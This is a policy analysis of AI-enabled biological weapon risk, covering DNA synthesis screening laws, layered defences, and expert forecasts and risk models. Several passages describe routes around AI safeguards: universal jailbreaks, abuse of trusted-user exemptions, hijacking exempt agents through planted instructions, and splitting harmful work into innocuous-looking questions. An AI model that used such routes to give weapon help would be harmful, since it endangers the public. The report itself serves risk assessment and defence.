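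| Aim | Measures | Attackers most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Managing access to information | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive AI systems | Lone individuals |
| Restricting materials | One: wider screening of biological products and the customers who buy them | Lone individuals |
| Detecting misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments | Determined attackers who can get round the restrictions |
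| Deterring attackers | Three: early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and rapid outbreak response | States and well-funded groups |

A lone individual has few alternatives when a model or a supplier refuses to help, so a single refusal may end the project. A state can often make what it cannot buy, and it can train its own specialists. The strategy says that such attackers "might be immune to access controls", and that defenders must instead persuade them that the drawbacks of an attack would be too great or the gains too small. Guerra told RAND that model safeguards alone would not slow a sophisticated state programme, but that early detection and attribution might.

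This division is sensible, but some attackers do not fit it. Attribution should be a stronger deterrent to a government that fears retaliation than to an individual who expects to die or wants the credit. It may also do more to discourage a state from using a weapon than from developing one. A trained scientist acting alone, as investigators believed Bruce Ivins did, may already have the knowledge and materials that the restrictions are meant to withhold.

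For scientists like that, oversight inside the laboratory matters more. The White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, on its principles, which are that some research is too risky to pursue, that the whole biomedical field must assess and monitor risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk work. The policy mainly concerns dangerous research, not malicious staff, but closer review of risky projects gives colleagues more chances to notice something wrong.

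RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, even though outbreak response begins after an attack. If a country can detect an outbreak early and protect people quickly, an attacker has less to gain. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), takes its title from the same idea. Preparedness also helps with natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so spending on it is useful even if nobody attacks.

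RAND designed the strategy for events at least ten times the scale of Covid-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Terrorists have so far attempted far smaller attacks. Screening and monitoring could help against those too, but measures that make sense against a catastrophe may be too expensive or intrusive for preventing a small attack.

Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) say in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* that researchers have done significant work evaluating whether AI could help create biological threats, but that steps to reduce the risk remain underdeveloped. They therefore collect policy and technology strategies from a range of sources.

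### Combining weak signals

RAND emphasises detection because some attackers will get past any restriction. An AI company may see a worrying series of questions, while a supplier sees an unusual order. Either one alone might not justify action, but together they could justify an investigation. RAND concludes that combining such information needs a shared system that no single company, agency or country can build.

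Such information often goes no further than the company that collected it. OpenAI, for example, did not tell US law enforcement about the people who had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that their non-profit, Sentinel Bio, wants to develop ways of passing signs of misuse to the authorities. They consider this an increasingly important complement to refusals and access controls. Sentinel Bio is also starting a programme on other suppliers that could notice misuse, such as contract research companies and automated laboratories.

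A shared system would help with the open-weight route, where no AI company can see the conversation but a supplier can still see an order. It would also collect a lot of information about innocent people. Most people in a national database would probably be virologists and vaccine researchers, just as Anthropic's own teams and testers produced most of the alarming transcripts on its contractor platforms. The system would need strict rules on who could search it and how much evidence would justify giving someone's name to the police.

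Restricting information could also slow medical research. Much of the data that could help someone design a weapon is public because biologists share it to speed up that research. Guerra told Axios that she favours large projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists get the datasets most open to misuse. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the change would mainly affect universities and research institutes.

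RAND warns that some of the measures will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Guerra told Axios in August that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If she is right, there is still time to build the slower defences, but developers release models much faster than governments set up institutions.

### How DNA screening works

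DNA screening is among the most developed defences outside AI. Biologists have long ordered custom synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Some laboratories now also have a *benchtop synthesiser*, a machine that makes DNA on site.

A supplier that screens its orders compares the requested DNA with *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. Both checks are necessary because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming in an order from a stranger.

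Companies began screening nucleic acid orders without any legal duty to do so. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists showed that they could build a virus chemically. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had developed screening software for suppliers.

Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage. They pay for software and staff and may annoy customers with questions, while a competitor can skip all of this and charge less. The careful companies' screening also protects the public less if a dangerous customer can shop elsewhere.

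Sentinel Bio has set four goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. Public information should not make it easy to work out which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. The last goal limits how much regulators can publish about failed tests, which will make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the system works.

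Monrad and colleagues, whose organisation has long promoted screening, strongly support it but no longer consider it enough without other safeguards, because both laboratory methods and AI have advanced. They are working on better screening tools and say they would give screening less priority if it became much less reliable.

### The new American rule

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, explains how the policy works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages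 and will apply in full from October 2027.

To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST sets. NIST will also test suppliers and software by simulating attacks on them. The earlier arrangements relied on companies to vouch for themselves.

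An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy.

Specialists mostly welcomed the policy, according to reactions collected by the journal *Science* and summarised by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but noted that NIST has much to do in little time and may not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the change to make misuse harder, but also to create a heavy workload for universities' biosafety officers.

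Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the machine rules apply only to new equipment. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back older machines but does not require it. She thinks screening is necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help however a pandemic began.

The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. RAND expects materials controls to stop a lone individual, but such a person is unlikely to have a federal grant, so for now the policy protects against them only indirectly. A future administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

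Two bipartisan bills would go further. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, and the House has its own version. The Senate bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to regulate the security of DNA synthesis. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, whoever its customers are.

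Such a law has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in its favour, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in rules that put part of the burden on another industry. The manufacturers would have to do the screening, but their support makes sense if a law would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

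California legislators have proposed similar requirements in Assembly Bill 1864. A signatory of the open letter argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, that separate state rules would be hard to administer and that the country needs a single enforced standard. The writer says that a regulation without audits or penalties is voluntary in practice.

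### The EU and the UK

The European Commission has proposed EU-wide rules in its Biotech Act. *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, describes screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesisers. An advisory group would also watch for new biosecurity risks, including those from AI models. The proposal describes existing national rules as "divergent or absent".

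The duties were not yet law in mid-2026. In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still described the act as a proposal. Ministers later agreed a negotiating position on a companion directive, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*, but that directive covers genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing, not screening.

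The UK relies on guidance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets out what the government expects of anyone who supplies, uses or passes on synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law. One option was to amend existing legislation to require suppliers to establish that their customers were legitimate.

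American rules may affect foreign suppliers before their own governments act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that companies abroad may adopt screening to keep selling to the United States. This could work faster than a treaty, but it gives suppliers without American customers no incentive to screen.

### Which defence covers which route

The table compares DNA screening with the main defences that AI developers control. "Vetting" means checks on trusted users and on staff, and "release decisions" include whether to publish a model's weights.

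| Defence | Jailbreak | Access meant for others | Insider misuse | Weight theft | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guards | Main defence | Help, unless the account is exempt | Help where they are running | No effect | No effect |
| Vetting | Little effect | Main defence | Helps | Helps against insiders | No effect |
| Insider controls | No effect | Help if staff leak a key | Main defence | Help | No effect |
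| Weight security | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Main defence | No effect |
| Release decisions | Help if the public cannot use the model | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Main defence |
| DNA order screening | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

A developer that puts all its resources into its classifier guard could leave the other four routes open. DNA screening applies to all five routes, but it is not the main defence against any of them, because it acts late and on only one of the things an attacker needs.

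Layered defences work best when they fail for different reasons. If an attacker had a one in five chance of getting past an AI company's safeguards and an independent one in five chance of getting past a supplier's, the chance of getting past both would be one in 25. But the same skill, money or stolen identity might help with both, which would make the real chance higher, especially for a state or a trained scientist.

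### What the law requires of AI developers

Laws on AI itself mostly require developers to manage risks, without specifying how strong each safeguard must be. The EU's AI Act goes furthest, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

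California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

At the federal level, several developers made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

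These rules cover the five routes unevenly. For jailbreaks and weight theft, the EU requires developers to reduce the risk and secure their models, while California mainly requires them to follow their own published plans. California's whistleblower protections and the auditors promised under the accord partly address insider misuse. Trusted access is covered least, because neither the AI Act nor the two state laws specify how a company must vet a biologist before relaxing its safeguards.

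None of the three laws bans publishing a capable model's weights. The AI Act exempts open models from some duties, but the most capable ones must still meet its duties on serious risks. Their developers must therefore assess the danger before publishing, which is the last point at which a regulator can affect what people download.

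## How do experts weigh the routes against one another?

Few experts have tried to compare the routes directly. The clearest attempt is in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which describes a publicly known universal jailbreak as the "most salient and likely" way for an attacker to get lasting help from the company's models. Other experts have estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, or how much AI might raise it, without dividing the risk among the routes.

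### Anthropic's list

Anthropic lists eight ways of getting lasting help and considers the other seven less likely than a public jailbreak.

| Way of getting lasting help | Anthropic's judgement in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Using a publicly known universal jailbreak | The most likely way, though such jailbreaks are rare where classifier guards run |
| 2. Finding a private universal jailbreak | Plausible, but even extensive testing turns up few |
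| 3. Getting a private jailbreak from someone else | Unlikely |
| 4. Exploiting a trusted user's exemption | Unlikely, though not implausible |
| 5. Stealing the weights | Very challenging for most attackers |
| 6. Using a stolen model that a thief has made widely available | Unlikely |
| 7. Redacted | Redacted |
| 8. Asking about harmless-looking subjects that inform the harmful work | Unlikely, because the guards are designed to limit it |

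Anthropic gives public jailbreaks special attention because, without its classifier guards, most attackers could look one up and get persistent guidance fairly easily. Their place at the top of the list therefore reflects where the company thinks its guards matter most, and is weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed today.

Below the top item, Anthropic's numbered list does not rank the routes by likelihood. Anthropic calls buying a jailbreak unlikely but is slightly less dismissive of the next item, misuse of an exemption. It gives no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether "unlikely" means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

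The list leaves out open-weight models because it covers only Anthropic's own models, which nobody can download. The public items also leave out employees and contractors who misuse a model they already have access to through their job, and this turned out to be a serious omission. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if its guards failed and the model could answer harmful questions, it would consider this somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak was available, but worse. It expected such failures to be rare, but by then the guards had been off on its contractor platforms for about nine months.

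Newer evidence also suggests that private jailbreaks are easier to find than Anthropic thought in February. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company built an automated system to attack its biological classifiers and compared the results with those of its human bug-bounty testers. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human testers had weeks or months.

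Anthropic had argued that private jailbreaks were scarce, since extensive testing found so few. The new result suggests the testers were missing some. Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from the August risk report, where the UK AI Security Institute appears to have been much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what is possible. However, Anthropic can fix any jailbreaks its own system finds, and an outsider would need to build a comparable system without losing their accounts. The change probably matters more for skilled attackers than for novices.

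Anthropic's emphasis changed little in its August report. Mowshowitz found that the discussion of classifiers mostly repeated earlier material, and he still objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic also considered whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent exempt from the safeguards by planting instructions in material the agent would read. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic thought an attacker was extremely unlikely to get significant help with a biological weapon this way.

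Anthropic's main argument on hijacking is that anyone who could reliably take over exempt agents could probably also take over ordinary ones and use them for free computing, which would be an easier and much larger business. Nobody is known to have built such a business. This is decent evidence that hijacking agents on a large scale is hard, but weaker evidence that a determined attacker who needs to succeed only once would fail.

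Any ranking also depends on the defences in place at the time. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it checks customers more strictly, limits zero data retention and makes distillation harder. If a company spent its whole budget on blocking the most likely route, another route could therefore become the most likely.

The list applies only to known weapons. Anthropic assesses new weapons separately because it expects their developers to be better resourced and more sophisticated. In February it rated that risk as low but with substantial uncertainty, one step above its rating for known weapons at the time. As protection, it described continued monitoring of what its models could do, rather than blocking particular routes. A ranking based on a novice copying a known weapon may not apply to an expert team working on a new one.

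### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how the risk would change if AI gained certain abilities, and if companies and governments took precautions.

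| What the experts were to assume | Median estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same ability, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

Enabling half of non-experts to make influenza adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline. The precautions remove 0.85 of those points, about 89% of the added risk. This is encouraging because it suggests experts think familiar measures could cancel most of the danger from an AI much more helpful than the models in the 2025 laboratory trial.

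The 89% is only illustrative because it comes from subtracting medians. A median is the middle answer, and a different person may give the middle answer to each question. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.5%, 1.25% and 3%, and only the most worried expert thinks the precautions would help, lowering their estimate to 0.1%. The median would fall from 1.25% to 0.5%, even though two of the three experts saw no benefit.

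The result also doesn't show which route is more likely. The safeguards on AI models combined a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models closed with protection against jailbreaking, and the 0.4% estimate also assumes a legal duty on suppliers to screen DNA orders and customers. An expert who thought open models were the main problem could give the same answer as one who worried only about jailbreaks, or one who trusted DNA screening to provide nearly all the protection. Even an estimate for the AI measures without the screening would still combine the jailbreak and open-weight routes.

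Another reason for caution is that the experts estimated a slightly higher risk if AI did well on a written test than if half of non-experts could make a virus, even though practical ability should be more alarming. They may have taken a high test score as a sign that AI had advanced in many other ways. Most of them did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The world in which o3 passed the test was probably not the one the experts had imagined, so its result doesn't show that the yearly risk had jumped to 1.5%.

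In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the laboratory trial's results before they were known. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% to finish with AI. In the trial, 6.6% finished with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI.

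The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, which was closer but still implied that AI would double the success rate. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Even so, people who know laboratory work well do not seem to predict reliably how well novices will do it, and risk assessments often rely on their opinion.

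Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The modest change is reasonable. The trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, but a trained scientist, a state or someone using a later model could also cause an outbreak. Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases, such as a leak from a legitimate laboratory, as human-caused. Safeguards on AI models would not prevent most such accidents, so part of the estimated risk is unrelated to the five routes.

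Forecasters also estimated the risk for different possible results of a repeat trial. If a quarter of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of novices could do the core tasks, it would be 1.3%. The fivefold gain in the first case would slightly more than double the estimated risk, which fits the view that laboratory skill is only one of several barriers. The forecasters did not expect such a large gain soon. They predicted a median success rate of 7% for the group with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

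The forecasters disagreed widely around these medians. In the original survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

Neither survey ranks the five routes. Both estimate how dangerous an AI's help could be once people have it, which affects the importance of every route. A policymaker deciding whether stolen weights matter more than stolen passwords would also need estimates of how many attackers would gain access by each route.

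### From a test score to a level of risk

Some researchers have questioned whether a model's abilities would lead to real-world harm at all. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. It cited a US national commission that had reached a similar view in January 2024. It added that getting information is only one of many steps in an attack, and called for better ways to model how access to information leads to harm.

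The claim about information is less convincing now, because 2025 models helped novices substantially with computer-based tasks. The point about the chain still has support, since the laboratory trial found no significant gain.

In a report for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, Righetti estimates six quantities: how many people have a given education, what share of them could synthesise a virus, how far detection and other obstacles would stop them, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. He combines these to get a yearly probability and an expected number of deaths.

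Righetti then adjusts the estimates for a future AI that passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it must enable an extra 10% of science and technology graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. It must also help produce attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. The table gives his rounded estimates before and after such an AI appears. The last column is the product of the others, with no allowance for people who would be caught or stopped.

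| Group | Number of people | Share able to synthesise a virus | Yearly attempts per million able people | Expected attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Science and technology bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.040 |

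Expected attempts rise from about one every 60 years to one every five years. Most of the increase comes from people with bachelor's degrees, because there are so many of them and so few of them can do the work today. The share of attempts by people with doctorates falls from just over half to less than a tenth.

Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% without such an AI and 1.0% with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, or to 50,000 if AI also helps people identify viruses that could cause an epidemic. His ranges are very wide. For example, he is 90% confident that the yearly chance with AI is between 0.15% and 13%.

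Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The rough agreement is encouraging, but less so than if the 11 had reached similar numbers independently, because they had seen his framework and evidence. Righetti notes that experts with similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about other dangers, including nuclear terrorism.

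Much of the value of such a model is that it shows which assumption people disagree about. Someone who thinks 1.0% is far too high can say whether they doubt that AI could teach laboratory skills, that so many people would try, or that one attack in five would become an epidemic. When new evidence appears, people can revise the estimate it affects and keep the others.

The risk model does not compare the routes, because its main estimates assume no further safeguards, which in effect means that everyone who wants the AI's help can get it. This is closest to the case of a very capable open-weight AI model whose refusals somebody has removed. For a narrower route, one would have to multiply the added risk by the share of would-be attackers who gain access. If one in a hundred did (an invented figure), the added risk would fall from 0.85 percentage points to less than 0.01.

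That calculation probably understates the risk from narrow routes, because attackers do not gain access at random. Someone persistent enough to get a jailbreak to work may also be persistent in the laboratory. Still, the calculation shows why a route that reaches very many people can matter more than one that gives a few people slightly better help.

### Lone attackers or states?

Righetti writes that misuse by states needs separate analysis, as do weapons such as anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. If his 0.15% for lone attackers is compared with the 0.3% in the forecasting surveys, lone attackers would account for about half of all the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Some specialists would find that hard to believe, since the 0.3% also covers states, organised groups and laboratory accidents. But different people produced the two figures by different methods, so the comparison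 can't establish how much of the risk comes from lone attackers.

People who worry more about states can point to the potential harm. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report put the chance that somebody would develop and use a new weapon much worse than Covid-19 at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. If such a weapon killed ten times as many people as Covid-19's 7 million confirmed deaths, the expected toll would be between 350 and 140,000 deaths a year. Righetti's figure for lone attackers with AI is 14,000, so on the published numbers well-resourced programmes could matter anywhere from about a fortieth as much as lone attackers to ten times as much.

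Mowshowitz, who thinks even the top of Anthropic's range is too low, also warns against taking much comfort from the absence of attacks. Very few people want to carry out an attack, and those who do face many obstacles. AI could therefore make an attack feasible well before anyone carries one out.

The line between lone attackers and states may also be less clear than it is in the models. Al Arabiya's *Danish intelligence says Iran poses increased terror threat* (2026) reports that Denmark's security service, PET, kept its overall terrorism threat level at four out of five in May, but said that the nature of the threat had changed and that state actors, particularly Iran, had become increasingly important over the past year.

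PET's assessment was about terrorism in general, so it is weak evidence about biological weapons, but it does reveal a gap in models of lone attackers. Righetti's definition excludes anyone who acts on a state's direction, so his model leaves out a single person working for a hostile government, even though that government might provide the money, materials or training that a lone attacker usually lacks.

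Which route looks most urgent depends on the attacker a government fears. A government that fears lone attackers should worry most about public jailbreaks and open models, because these require the least money and help. One that fears state programmes should give more weight to theft, while expecting states to have other options, including their own models.

### Novices or trained scientists?

Anthropic's list of routes is based on a novice attacker, who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. By September 2026 the company was also worried about people who need much less help. According to The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic said in its threat report that safeguards on its 2025 models had concentrated on novices trying to recreate known weapons, because those models were well below the level at which they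 could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For its current models, Anthropic wrote, "we cannot make that same assurance".

Anthropic had taken a similar view in its August risk report. According to The Next Web, the company thought its models might significantly help the people it worries about with new weapons, even though the models did not meet its reworded threshold.

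Righetti's figures suggest that the dispute depends on how much AI improves novices' laboratory skills. In his main scenario, it improves them so much that novices account for most of the added risk. The 2025 trial did not find such an improvement. If AI doubled the share of people with doctorates who could make a virus, as Righetti assumes, but helped no one else, expected attempts would rise by only about half, from 0.017 to 0.026 a year. People with doctorates would make more than two thirds of those attempts.

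Novices are the greater danger if AI can teach laboratory skills well, while trained scientists are if it remains mainly a research assistant. The total risk is much higher in the first case. The evidence from 2025 points to the second, but nobody has published a trial of comparable size with 2026 models.

The known cases of biological misuse also involve scientists. Only one case in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026*, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos models. That may be a sign that the stronger safeguards on those models work. But Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and Anthropic could only describe misuse it had noticed.

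If trained scientists are the main concern, some of the items that Anthropic considers unlikely deserve more attention. A scientist is better placed than a novice to qualify for an exemption, get a job testing models, or divide a project into questions that look like ordinary research. A public jailbreak is still a risk in a novice's hands, but the order of the list depends on an assumption about the attacker that Anthropic has started to doubt.

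### Closed models or open ones?

The experts' estimate fell to 0.4%, the most optimistic figure in the forecasting survey, on the assumption that frontier models had to keep their weights closed and that major economies made DNA suppliers screen orders and customers. Neither requirement is yet in force across the major economies, so the figure does not show how well people are protected now. It is evidence that experts think these precautions would work in combination.

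Anthropic's February rating needs a similar qualification. Anthropic said that its "very low" rating described the risk its own models added to the risk from other developers' systems. It believed the same rating would hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. But safeguards vary widely between developers, so the rating does not measure how much risk the industry poses in practice.

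There is also much less evidence about misuse of open models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic argues that AI companies will see signs of danger in real-world use that governments cannot. This is true only of hosted services, so a count of known incidents would make hosted models look more popular among attackers even if most attackers had switched to open ones.

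Experts who rank open models first stress how many people can get them, while those who rank closed models first stress that these have the newest abilities. Righetti's model suggests a way to test both positions. Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with one group using the best open model and another using the best closed model with its safeguards removed. If both groups did equally well, securing the closed model would add little protection against novices. If only the closed model's group improved, jailbreaks and theft would deserve more attention until open models caught up.
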